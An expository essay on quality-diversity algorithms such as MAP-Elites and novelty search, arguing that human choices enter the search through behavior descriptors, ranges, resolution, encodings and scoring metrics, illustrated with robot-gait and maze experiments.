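# Behavior descriptors in quality-diversity search and the human choices in them

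## How quality-diversity search works

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that return a large collection of solutions instead of a single best one. The solutions should differ from one another, and each should be about as good as its kind can be. For robot designs, an ordinary optimizer returns the fastest robot it has found, while a quality-diversity algorithm returns the fastest tall robot, the fastest short one, the fastest heavy one and so on, often a few thousand in all. The name comes from *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015). In *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) counted 716 publications on the subject between 2015 and 2024, with uses in robotics, video games, software testing and the design of molecules.

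The field grew partly out of opposition to goal-directed search. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) argued that natural evolution has no obvious single target and often favors organisms for being different as well as for being better. They suggested that the analogy between evolution and optimization may have been a mistake, and hoped that the new algorithms might one day generate an "endless procession of uniquely interesting artifacts". This raises the question of whether searching for variety instead of a goal removes human aims from the search, or whether those aims enter through the definition of variety.

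Whether a search for variety needs human aims matters for building AI that explores science without being told what people want. If it needs none, it offers a way to build such a system without first deciding which results are worthwhile. But if the definition of variety already contains human aims, someone still has to choose them, and readers of the results should know which ones were chosen.

### The parts of the search

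In one example, a six-legged robot has to walk forward. A list of 36 numbers sets how its legs move, and any such list is a candidate solution, x. The fitness of a candidate, f(x), is a number that measures how well it performs, here the robot's forward speed. The example follows one of the first uses of quality-diversity search, a project that used its collection of gaits to keep a damaged robot walking. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes the project.

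A simple way to search for a fast gait is to take the fastest one so far, change it a little, and keep the change if the speed goes up. Suppose the search finds early on that a six-legged robot can drag itself along with two legs. Lifting all six feet in rhythm would eventually be much faster, but early versions of that gait are slower than dragging, so the search discards them. Researchers use the term "deception" for cases like this, where selecting for a higher fitness score keeps the search from reaching a better solution.

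Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. They compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers as they pull apart. To get free, one first has to push the fingers together, which looks like losing ground. Many problems have similar stepping stones, intermediate solutions that score badly but lie on the only path to a good one. Lehman and Stanley attribute deception to the objective function itself, so a better method of optimizing the same score may not help.

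A quality-diversity algorithm also measures every candidate's behavior descriptor, b(x), a short vector that describes what kind of solution the candidate is. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) explains that the descriptor typically describes how a solution solves the problem, while fitness quantifies how well. For the walking robot, b(x) could hold six numbers, one per leg, each giving the share of time that the foot spends on the ground. A gait that keeps the left front foot mostly off the ground would have a low number for that leg, whatever its speed.

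All possible values of the descriptor make up the behavior space, and the algorithm uses distance in that space to measure how different two behaviors are. If the descriptor records only foot contacts, two gaits with the same contacts count as the same behavior, even if one glides and the other lurches.

The algorithm stores the solutions it finds in an archive, draws the parents of new candidates from it, and returns it at the end of the run. MAP-Elites, the standard quality-diversity algorithm, divides behavior space into a grid and keeps at most one solution in each cell. Dividing each of the six foot-contact numbers into five bands gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A seventh measurement divided the same way would multiply that number by five, which is one reason descriptors stay short.

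### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015) set out the algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, and Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, still treat it as the canonical one. Before any search begins, the user picks the fitness function f(x). The user then picks the measurements that make up b(x), and the bands follow from the user's preference or from the computing power at hand. Mouret and Clune are open about this. Their abstract promises a map over "dimensions of variation that a user gets to choose". The rest runs by itself:

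1. Generate a batch of random candidates. Measure f(x) and b(x) for each and put it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several fall into one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all, and copy the solution in it.
3. Vary the copy, either by changing some of its numbers at random or by mixing in numbers from a second stored solution.
4. Run the new candidate, usually in a simulator, and measure its fitness and its descriptor.
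5. Look up the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the candidate there. If the cell has an occupant with lower fitness, the candidate replaces it. Otherwise discard the candidate.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the computing budget runs out, often after several million rounds.

MAP-Elites differs from ordinary optimization in the last step. Suppose a stored gait reaches 0.20 metres per second, and its offspring, which holds one middle leg in the air most of the time, reaches 0.12. A search for speed alone would discard the offspring. MAP-Elites compares it only with the gait stored in the cell for gaits that rarely use that leg. If that cell is empty, MAP-Elites keeps the slow gait, and a later descendant may turn out to be fast.

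In mathematical form, the aim is to find, for every point b in behavior space, the solution

x_b = argmax f(x), subject to b(x) = b,

that is, the fittest candidate among all those whose descriptor equals b. A grid with M cells turns this into M separate optimization problems, one per cell, as *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) spells out.

Solving for one cell at a time would be wasteful, because a gait's descriptor is known only after the gait has been simulated. Many different lists of 36 numbers may produce the same foot contacts, and no one knows in advance which ones do. A search devoted to one cell would discard every gait that landed in another cell. Cully and Demiris cite an earlier algorithm of the same family that built a collection of gaits for walking in every direction. It was at least five times faster than optimizing each gait independently,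 and about ten times more accurate.

Keeping unusual solutions also helps against deception. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that took an eight-pixel "retina" as input and were meant to detect whether both halves contained an object. Fitness was the percentage of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. The descriptor combined connection cost and modularity, which is roughly how far a network splits into separate clusters. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune think this is probably because the problem is deceptive. When they traced the ancestry of four good networks, the lineages often passed through distant regions of the map. They labelled all their experiments preliminary, so the size of the advantage is less certain than the mechanism.

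Some cells stay empty however long the search runs. A robot with a certain height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may miss a solution that exists.

### Where the objective sits

MAP-Elites has a fitness function. Whenever two gaits meet in a cell, speed settles which one survives, and it does so in every cell of the grid. "Objective-free" can therefore at most describe the diversity half of the algorithm, the part that lets a slow gait live because no stored gait steps the way it does. (Novelty search, an older relative, drops fitness altogether and selects only for difference.)

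The diversity in quality-diversity search depends on the descriptor b(x), which the user usually chooses. Mouret and Clune describe an example involving soft robots, although they use it to make a different point. An earlier project had evolved simulated robots out of four materials, one of them stiff like bone. The evolved robots rarely contained the bone-like material, and the researchers tried many parameters and environments to encourage its use, with little success. They could have added a reward for bone to the fitness function, but they did not know how much bone to ask for, and the reward might have produced robots with too much. Mouret and Clune instead included the amount of bone in the descriptor and looked at the best robot for each amount.

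After that change, the fitness function has no term for bone, but the researchers' interest in bone still influences the search and now shapes the whole archive.

*Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes the benefit to the user as the freedom to select among solutions after the search, without writing every preference into an objective. The soft-robot researchers no longer had to specify the best amount of bone, but they still had to decide that bone was worth varying, rather than color, symmetry, or the noise the robot makes.

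According to *Exploring open-ended gameplay features with Micro RollerCoaster Tycoon* (2021), quality-diversity algorithms generally require the user to specify by hand the dimensions along which they want diversity, except for a few methods that work out a descriptor automatically. Qin and colleagues observe that a walking robot's speed is easy to write down as a fitness function, but that the choice among gait symmetry, joint usage and body posture as descriptors is "largely arbitrary" and heavily influences the resulting diversity.

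### Archives without a grid

Some quality-diversity algorithms use an unstructured archive instead of cells. The archive is a list of solutions with their descriptors, and a distance threshold stops it from filling up with near-copies. In Cully and Demiris's version, a new gait joins the archive if its nearest neighbor in behavior space is farther away than a fixed distance l.

If the nearest neighbor is closer than l, the new gait can replace it only if the gait is at least l from its second-nearest neighbor and is either fitter than the nearest neighbor or farther from the other stored solutions. A small loss in fitness or distance is acceptable if the proportional gain in the other is at least as large.

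The rule is this complicated because a simpler one failed. When a fitter solution could always replace its nearest neighbor, the archive gradually lost coverage at the edges of behavior space. Cully and Demiris call this erosion. If fast gaits were easier to find in the middle of the space, for example, each replacement near the border would move the archive's edge slightly inward.

With an unstructured archive, the user doesn't have to set the limits of behavior space or divide it into bands, and can use complicated descriptors such as images. The user must still choose a descriptor, a way to measure distance between descriptors, and a value for l, which sets how different two gaits must be for the archive to keep both. If l is tiny, the archive fills with gaits that hardly differ, and if l is large, it holds only a handful.

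### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers mostly judge a finished archive by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. QD-score is the sum of the fitness values of all the solutions in the cells,

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ,

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the fitness of the solution in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. Qin and colleagues give a small example. On a grid of five by five, an algorithm fills 16 of the 25 cells, with fitness values between 70 and 95. Coverage is 16/25, or 0.64, and the values add up to a QD-score of 1,359. (Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that are possible to fill, which gives a higher figure wherever some cells are out of reach.)

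An archive can fill every cell and still hold many poor solutions. Pugh, Soros and Stanley ran MAP-Elites on simulated wheeled robots that had to drive through a maze. Their descriptor recorded which of four compass directions a robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal scored 1,000, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Seventeen of the 20 runs scored 950,000 or more. The worst of the other three scored only 421,000, although all three had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end near the start instead of reaching the goal, facing each required direction in turn.

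Both numbers also depend on the behavior space someone chose to measure in. Some searches in the maze study used a different descriptor, the robot's final position. Pugh, Soros and Stanley scored those by compass direction too, because that was the variety they wanted to collect. Each cell counts equally in the sum, which reflects their explicit assumption that all parts of behavior space are equally important. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed scores that don't use a grid, since its cells divide the space artificially, but their scores still use distances between descriptors.

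An archive's coverage depends on the descriptor used to measure it, as the six-legged robot shows. An archive of several thousand gaits that all walk straight ahead but differ in their foot contacts may have high coverage on a grid of foot contacts. Cully and Demiris's experiment on walking in every direction used a different descriptor, the robot's position after three seconds. On that grid, the same gaits all fall along a single line of cells, so coverage is much lower. Which figure matters depends on whether the user wants a robot that can turn or one with many alternative ways of walking straight.

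## What a behavior descriptor decides

For each cell, MAP-Elites tries to maximize f(x) subject to b(x) lying in that cell. The fitness function f is the same for every cell. Only the condition changes, and it depends on the descriptor and the cell borders, so whoever chooses those decides which problems the search works on. If b(x) records foot contacts, one problem is to find the fastest gait that hardly uses the left front leg. If b(x) instead records how far the robot's body rolls from side to side, no cell is reserved for that gait, though the search may still come across it.

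The list of cells is also complete before the search tests its first gait. Mouret and Clune count this as a drawback, because MAP-Elites cannot add new kinds of cells during the search. In nature, new niches do appear over time, as when beavers create environments in which other species specialize.

During the run, the cells determine which solutions compete and which become parents. The slower of two gaits in the same cell is permanently discarded, even if it was unusual in ways the descriptor does not measure. Each occupied cell is equally likely to supply a parent, so a kind of gait that occupies a hundred cells supplies, on average, a hundred times as many parents as a kind that occupies one.

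The supply of parents affects what the search finds later. Mouret and Clune traced the parents of stored neural networks and found that most came from nearby on the map, and none in their sample came from more than halfway across it. A region with few cells therefore probably gets few parents that could improve it. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* that with only one cell, every solution competes with every other and MAP-Elites becomes a plain hill climber.

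### Four gaits and two descriptors

For example, suppose a search for fast gaits produces only these four. Contact time is the share of the trial that one particular leg spends on the ground, and body roll runs from 0 (steady) to 1 (violent).

| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Contact time of the leg | Body roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.22 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | 0 | 0.8 |

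One user divides the gaits into two cells by contact time, with the border at 0.25. A and B fall in the upper cell, and the archive keeps A because it is faster. C and D fall in the lower cell, and the archive keeps C.

Another user divides the same gaits by body roll, with the border at 0.5. A beats C in one cell and B beats D in the other, so this archive holds A and B. Both users have filled all their cells, but the second has the higher QD-score, 0.62 against 0.54.

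Then the leg breaks. A and B both depend on it, and their speed falls to 0.04 m/s. C never put that leg on the ground, so it still walks at 0.22 m/s. The first user has a usable gait and the second does not, because the second archive discarded C for being slower than A. The second user never decided to exclude gaits that spare the leg, but lost C by choosing a descriptor that didn't measure leg use.

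A different accident would favor the second user. On ground where only strongly rolling gaits make progress, the first archive would be useless and the second would still have B. Neither descriptor is better in general, and choosing one amounts to a bet on which differences will matter later. (Experiments with damaged robots, described in a later section, measure how much such a bet can be worth.)

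Measuring both contact and roll would give four cells and keep all four gaits. But every added measurement multiplies the number of cells, so users cannot keep adding measurements to avoid choosing among them.

### The same measurement on another scale

Two descriptors can contain the same information and still produce different archives. Let a solution be a single number x between 0 and 1, and divide behavior space into four equal cells, with borders at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the descriptor b is x, solutions below x = 0.5 fall into two of the four cells. If b is x², they fall into only one, because x² stays below 0.25 until x reaches 0.5. Solutions above 0.5 then cover the other three cells.

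x and x² can each be computed from the other, so they carry the same information as descriptors. But once all cells are full, an archive with b = x keeps two solutions from the lower half of the range of x and draws half of its parents there, while an archive with b = x² keeps one and draws a quarter. In practice, an engineer who wants robots that put their feet down in different ways might have to choose between recording the speed at which a foot hits the ground and the energy of the impact, which grows with the square of that speed.

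Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) report in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* how much a change of scale can matter. In one of their tasks, an algorithm rebuilds Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* from 1,024 colored circles. The descriptor consists of five measurements, each from 0 to 1: average circle size, variation in size, spread of colors, harmony of hues and degree of clustering. Their algorithm replaces each value b with log(b/(1 − b)) before comparing distances between values. This stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 0.9 to 0.99 becomes slightly longer than the step from 0.5 to 0.9.

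Without the stretching, the QD-score fell from about 5,090 to 2,960. The result comes from one task and one algorithm, with only three runs for the version without stretching, but the gap is many times larger than the variation between runs. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the scale because their mathematics assumes a behavior space without limits, not to make a claim about which pictures differ from which.

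### Where people choose

Writing a program to measure how much each foot touches the ground requires several decisions. In the version that Vassiliades and colleagues used, the simulator checks whether each foot is on the ground every 15 milliseconds for five seconds, and the descriptor is the average of the readings for each leg.

The measurement is yes or no, so a foot that barely brushes the floor counts the same as one that carries the robot's weight. Averaging also removes the order of events. A leg that stays on the floor for the first half of the trial and in the air for the second scores 0.5, and so does a leg that steps regularly throughout.

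The designer also chooses the time window that the descriptor covers. Vassiliades and colleagues tested descriptors for simulated wheeled robots in a maze, ranging from the robot's final position (two numbers) to 500 points along its path (1,000 numbers). Two robots that reach the goal by opposite routes share a cell if the descriptor records only final position, but can have separate cells if it records the 500 points.

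To see whether the difference mattered, they blocked passages to make 16 new mazes, each with a single open route, and tested the stored robots in them. The best robot did about equally well whichever descriptor had produced the archive, so a cruder descriptor does not always make an archive less useful. In every maze, the median result was within one robot radius (10 units) of the goal. The share of good robots rose slightly, from about 2% with final positions to 3 or 4% with the longest paths. These robots had distance sensors and a compass pointing to the goal, which may have let a single controller find several routes.

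The user also has to set the range of each measurement. Contact time runs from 0 to 1 by definition, but energy use per metre has no natural maximum. If the user guesses a maximum of 1,000 units and divides the range into ten bands, but no gait uses more than 100, every gait lands in the lowest band. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that a wrong range can hurt performance by making the cells too large or too small.

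The right resolution depends on what the archive is for. In the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues compared archives of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 cells. The best robot in the archive improved with more cells, but a larger share of robots came within 100 units of the goal with 50 cells than with 500 or 5,000. Someone who picks a stored robot at random would therefore prefer the smaller archive.

When an algorithm compares distances between gaits, the distance formula can change which of two gaits is closer to a third. Suppose one gait differs from a reference gait by 0.4 in the contact time of a single leg, and another differs by 0.1 in each of four legs. By Euclidean distance, the first is 0.4 away and the second 0.2. If the formula instead adds up the square roots of the differences and squares the sum, the first is 0.4 away and the second 1.6, so the order reverses. Vassiliades and colleagues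 tried both formulas and found no significant difference in how well the archives worked when mazes were blocked or robots were damaged, so this particular choice may often matter little.

Fitness determines which solution the archive keeps for each kind of behavior. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) built an archive for a robot arm with 12 joints, using the hand's position as the descriptor. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, and their fitness function favored combinations in which the angles are similar to one another. An engineer who cared more about avoiding an obstacle would use a different fitness function and fill the same cells with different postures.

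The encoding, which is how a list of numbers represents a solution, limits which solutions can enter the archive. Scarton and Hagg (2023), in *On the Suitability of Representations for Quality Diversity Optimization of Shapes*, compared five encodings for the rough shapes of building developments. The descriptor was the total built area and the number of separate buildings. One encoding stored the height of each of 154 plots of land directly, and another stored the positions and sizes of a fixed number of rectangles. With three rectangles, the search can't produce a design with four or more separate buildings, so the cells for those designs stay empty, which could be mistaken for evidence that such designs don't work.

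Some of the indirect encodings gave more diverse archives than the direct encoding, which stores the heights one by one. An earlier comparison on robots, *How do different encodings influence the performance of the MAP-Elites algorithm?* (Tarapore, Clune and colleagues, 2016), found instead that direct encodings filled the archive more easily. This was probably because a small change in the numbers more often led to a similar behavior.

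An algorithm can also learn its encoding. In *Automating Representation Discovery with MAP-Elites*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2020) trained an encoding on the solutions already in the archive, for problems that included a gait described by 720 numbers. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain that an encoding learned this way reproduces the current pattern for good solutions and cannot find a better one. Gaier and colleagues therefore combined it with ordinary random changes.

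Finally, someone chooses how to score the result, and that choice can change which algorithm wins. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared their algorithm with CMA-MAEGA on the Vermeer task. CMA-MAEGA had slightly higher coverage, filling 5.85% of cells against 5.68%. But their algorithm had the higher Vendi Score, which estimates how many clearly distinct solutions a collection contains, at 5.49 against 3.93. They explain that CMA-MAEGA had covered a smaller region more densely. The Vendi Score needs a setting for how close two solutions must be to count as similar, and they chose it by a rule of thumb.

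Vassiliades and colleagues avoided both coverage and QD-score, partly because neither shows whether an archive has the "right" diversity for the task. They instead tested the archives on blocked mazes and robots with a missing leg. These tests come closer to what a user needs, but someone still has to decide which passages to block.

### What newer algorithms remove

Several newer algorithms need fewer of these settings. CVT-MAP-Elites, introduced by Vassiliades and colleagues, replaces the bands on each axis with a fixed number of cells. Before the search starts, a program scatters many random points over behavior space and groups them into, say, 5,000 clusters. The center of each cluster becomes the center of a cell, and each new solution goes to the cell with the nearest center. The search otherwise runs like ordinary MAP-Elites.

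In CVT-MAP-Elites, the number of cells doesn't multiply with each new measurement. An ordinary grid that splits each of 50 measurements into two bands would have about 10¹⁵ cells, while CVT-MAP-Elites can work with 1,000 measurements and 5,000 cells. Users don't have to reduce behavior to a handful of numbers, which removes one of the main reasons for leaving aspects of it out.

They still choose the measurements, the number of cells, the distance formula and the region in which to scatter the points. In the maze, random points would describe paths on which the robot jumps across the maze from one moment to the next, and the cells around those paths would stay empty. Vassiliades and colleagues knew that the robot moves at most two units per step, so they drew only paths that it might be able to follow.

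One test on the six-legged robot used all 36 numbers that define a gait as the gait's descriptor. Nobody then has to choose how to measure behavior, but the encoding determines which gaits count as different. Two gaits with different numbers count as different even if the robot walks the same way in both.

Soft QD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, does away with cells altogether. They compare each solution to a lamp that lights up the behavior space around it. Better solutions shine more brightly, and the light fades with distance. The brightness at a point b is

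v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²),

where fₙ and bₙ are the fitness and descriptor of solution n, and σ sets how far the light reaches. The score of a collection is the total brightness over the whole behavior space. Because this total is hard to calculate, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes an approximation:

Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²).

The first sum rewards fitness. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of solutions, and the penalty is largest when both are good and close together. The width γ is proportional to σ.

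In the four-gait example, the choice of descriptor still determines which gaits survive after the cells are removed. Suppose there is room for two gaits and γ is 0.5. With contact time as the descriptor, A and C score 0.48 together, while A and B score only 0.32 because their contact times are so similar. With body roll, A and B score 0.55, and A and C score 0.29. In both cases, the winning pair is the best of all six possible pairs and the same pair that the grid kept.

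The width γ matters as well. If it is 0.03 instead of 0.5, even a 0.1 difference in contact time counts as complete, and the penalty almost disappears. A and B now win on contact time too, by 0.62 to 0.54, and the search loses the gait that would have worked with the broken leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found in the Vermeer task that a larger γ gives more variety and lower average quality, and they used different values for different tasks. SQUAD also needs fitness and descriptor to change smoothly with the solution, so that it can calculate which direction leads to improvement. A yes-or-no reading of foot contact would need some smoothing first.

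| Choice | MAP-Elites | CVT-MAP-Elites | Soft QD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and time window | Yes, but only a few measurements | Yes, and possibly hundreds | Yes, but only smooth ones |
| Range | Limits for each axis | Limits, or a rule for drawing plausible behaviors | No limits, but a change of scale if the measurements have them |
| Resolution | Bands for each axis | Number of cells | Width γ and number of solutions |
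| Distance | Follows from the bands | Yes | Yes |
| Fitness | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only a smooth one |
| Encoding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation metric | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) adjusts each solution's fitness during the search, so it also needs no grid or limits on behavior space. Like the other two, it makes the lower levels of the list easier to handle but leaves the top level to the user.

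### Whether the choices are hidden

Researchers name, plot and criticize a descriptor's axes, so the axes are not hidden, even if the descriptor acts as an objective. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write that the choice of descriptor determines the shape of the resulting collection and often takes expertise. *AutoQD* (2025) calls the reliance on hand-coded descriptors a fundamental limitation of these algorithms. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality-diversity search to sounds, warns that hand-defined descriptors may miss important relationships.

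Vassiliades and colleagues took their walking task from an earlier project. They report the five-second trial, the 15-millisecond readings and the five bands per leg as settings, without arguing for them. Two years later, Vassiliades and Mouret used the same trial and readings. Anyone who reads the papers can find these numbers, but a setting that passes from one paper to the next soon stops looking like a decision. Someone who sees only the finished map sees the names of the axes but nothing about sensors or encodings.

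An archive also doesn't show which solutions were discarded. The user who sorted the four gaits by body roll sees two full cells and two fast gaits, but can't tell from the archive that a gait like C ever existed.

### How a descriptor differs from an objective

A descriptor determines where the search looks but, unlike an objective, doesn't rank solutions as better or worse. Suppose a user replaces the time a leg spends on the ground with the time it spends in the air. The same gaits still fall into the same groups, so the archive keeps the same gaits and only the order of the cells changes. If the user reverses the fitness function instead, the archive keeps the slowest gait in each group.

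Another experiment by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis uses the same kind of measurement for both the fitness and the descriptor. An algorithm searches for computer-generated portraits, and a model called CLIP scores how well each portrait matches a sentence. The fitness is the match with "A photo of a detective from a noir film", and a higher match is always better. One part of the descriptor compares how well the portrait matches a sentence about a smiling person with how well it matches one about a frowning person. The search is meant to find portraits with high fitness at both ends of that scale.

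The distinction is less sharp when the cells are uneven. In the example with x and x², large values don't count as better on either scale, but x² gives them three of the four cells and, once the archive is full, three quarters of the parents. Vassiliades and colleagues mention that a designer could deliberately place more cells along some dimensions than others. This would direct more of the search toward differences along those dimensions without ranking any solution above another.

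A descriptor can also contain the goal. If a user makes the robot's distance from a maze's exit one of the axes, one cell will be for robots that have reached the exit, and the search will try to fill that cell like any other.

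## Novelty search: no fitness function, but a chosen measure of behavior

Unlike MAP-Elites, novelty search has no fitness function. It breeds from the candidates that behave least like those already evaluated, so it seems the most likely algorithm in this family to search without human aims. In its best-known result, selecting robots for novelty solved a maze with misleading dead ends in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting them for getting close to the goal solved it in 3.

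Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search to get around deception. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know its stepping stones in advance and write them into a fitness function, so the algorithm rewards novelty instead.

Their example is a two-legged robot learning to walk. Scoring robots by distance favors the one that falls over farthest from the start, and falling farther probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards a robot for falling in a new way. Once the search has tried the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

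Novelty search has a limited range of behaviors to explore, because walls and physics rule out most ways to be different and many different controllers produce the same behavior. The experiments also used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with tiny neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so the search tends to find simple behaviors before complicated ones.

### The novelty score

The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance in behavior space from its k nearest neighbors:

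ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), b(μᵢ)), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor. The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they first appeared. A candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive, and the highest scorers become parents.

Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its three nearest neighbors. Its novelty is 3. If three later robots each stop 1 metre away from it, its novelty falls to 1, although its behavior hasn't changed. Selecting for novelty therefore keeps moving the search away from places it has already visited.

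Novelty search has no fitness function f(x), but a person still supplies the descriptor b(x) and the distance formula. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". Someone also has to define the goal, because the program checks each candidate against it and stops when one meets it.

### The maze and its measure

In the maze experiment, a neural network steers a simulated robot that has six sensors for obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings under three kinds of selection: by closeness to the goal at the end of the trial, by novelty, and at random. On the easier of two maps, fitness search and novelty search each succeeded in all 40 runs, but fitness search averaged about 56,000 trials and novelty search about 18,000. On the harder map, where a robot has to move well away from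 the goal before it can reach it, fitness search did no better than random selection, which solved the maze in 4 of 40 runs.

The descriptor was the robot's final position, given as two coordinates, so the behavior space is a map of the maze. Success also depends on final position, since a robot solves the maze if it ends within five units of a certain point. All the solutions therefore lie inside one small circle on the map. Because the maze is enclosed, a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually find one inside that circle.

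Lehman and Stanley chose this measure because the task is to reach a place, and how the robot gets there doesn't matter. They argue that the comparison is fair, since the fitness score also depends only on the final position. That is a good answer to the suspicion that novelty search had extra information, and moving the goal to another corner would leave every novelty score unchanged. But the designers knew that the goal was a place, and they designed the algorithm to look for new places.

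### Changing the measure

Further trials on the harder map help separate the benefit of seeking novelty from that of a good measure. In one, the descriptor was the fitness score. The search looked for robots whose distance from the goal was new, whether large or small, so two robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal.

| What selection rewarded | Runs that solved the harder map |
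|---|---|
| A small final distance from the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 4 of 40 |
| A new final distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| A new final position | 39 of 40 |

Searching for varied scores instead of high ones raised the number of successes from 3 to 11. Using final position instead of the score as the descriptor raised it further, to 39. The change of descriptor therefore accounts for most of the gain on this map, but this is only one maze, and the two effects may not be additive elsewhere.

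The exact form of a position measure mattered much less. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per trial, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, the search was no worse. They also laid grids over the maze and treated all final positions in a square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. It was slowest with 16 squares, where it needed about 117,000 trials on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions. Even with four squares, it usually solved a maze that the fitness search almost never solved.

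Removing two of the maze's outer walls hurt novelty search far more, because robots could then drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness search in 2 of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The walls had helped novelty search by limiting which new positions a robot could reach.

### Walking without a reward for walking

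The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network received only two inputs, which showed whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass at every second. Over 50 runs, gaits from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for the fitness search. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from the fitness search covered 6.8 meters.

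Lehman and Stanley squared the robot's offset from its starting point before comparing gaits, to match a fitness function that was also a squared distance. This stretches one end of the scale, as in the earlier example of x and x². The novelty formula then squares the differences again, so for a single reading, the gap between 3 and 4 metres counts 49 times as much as the gap between 0 and 1. Lehman and Stanley describe the novelty measure here as entirely agnostic about what is good or bad, and it does score falling over in a new place no lower than walking to one, but it also makes robots far from the start look more different from one another than robots near it.

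That favors distance, though in no particular direction. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the squaring.

### When two behaviors should count as the same

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, asked what makes one measure of behavior better than another, and answered in terms of a candidate's descendants. They define a candidate's "descendant fitness probability" as the chance that mutation alone will give it a descendant of a certain fitness after a certain number of generations. If two candidates have the same chances at every level of fitness, exploring from both is redundant, and the measure should treat them as the same. If their chances are very different, treating them as the same can make the search lose an important stepping stone.

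To test this, they used a 100-by-100 grid where candidates started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite corner. Each candidate consisted of four points, but only the first had to reach the goal. When the descriptor recorded all four points, 29 of 70 runs hadn't finished after two million trials. When it recorded only the first, the search took about 63,000 trials on average.

They then folded the grid so that each square counted as the same behavior as its mirror image. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal pairs squares that are equally far from the goal, and it reduced the average to about 27,000 trials. Folding along the other diagonal gives a behavior space of the same size, but it pairs squares near the start with squares near the goal, so the starting corner and the goal count as one behavior. With this fold, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

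The first fold works because it merges squares that are equally likely to lead to the goal. The number of distinct behaviors can't explain the gap between the two folds. The designer has to know where the goal is to pick the first fold.

Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two measures of a robot's behavior, its final position and a record of eight positions along its path, in three mazes. The final position worked better in one maze, and there was no significant difference in another. In the third, a star-shaped maze with narrow corridors, the final position worked much worse, contrary to their prediction. They speculate that many robots took different routes but got stuck at nearly the same place in the corridors, and that the route affected what their offspring could do.

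Their test of a good measure also does not show how to find one, because it requires calculating the prospects of every candidate's descendants. That is infeasible in a realistic task, and anyone who could do it would already have solved the problem. They conclude that novelty search "relies on a form of prior knowledge that is inherently connected to" fitness. The experiment with the folds supports this conclusion, although the robustness of position measures in Lehman and Stanley's maze suggests that the knowledge can be quite rough.

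### Measures aligned with the task

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a measure of behavior "aligned" with quality to the degree that finding new behaviors tends to lead to higher fitness. They expect good alignment when each behavior goes with a narrow range of fitness values and neighboring behaviors have similar best values. A robot's final position in a maze meets both conditions fairly well, but the direction it mostly faces during each fifth of its trial does not, because a robot can produce every pattern of directions without ever reaching the goal.

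They compared these two measures in 900 runs, with 15 search methods and three mazes. Two of the mazes were much harder than the one described earlier, with several large traps and strict time limits. In both, every method that used final position made significantly more progress towards the goal than plain fitness search, while every method that used only direction made significantly less. In the hardest maze, only one of the direction methods found any solutions, two in 20 runs.

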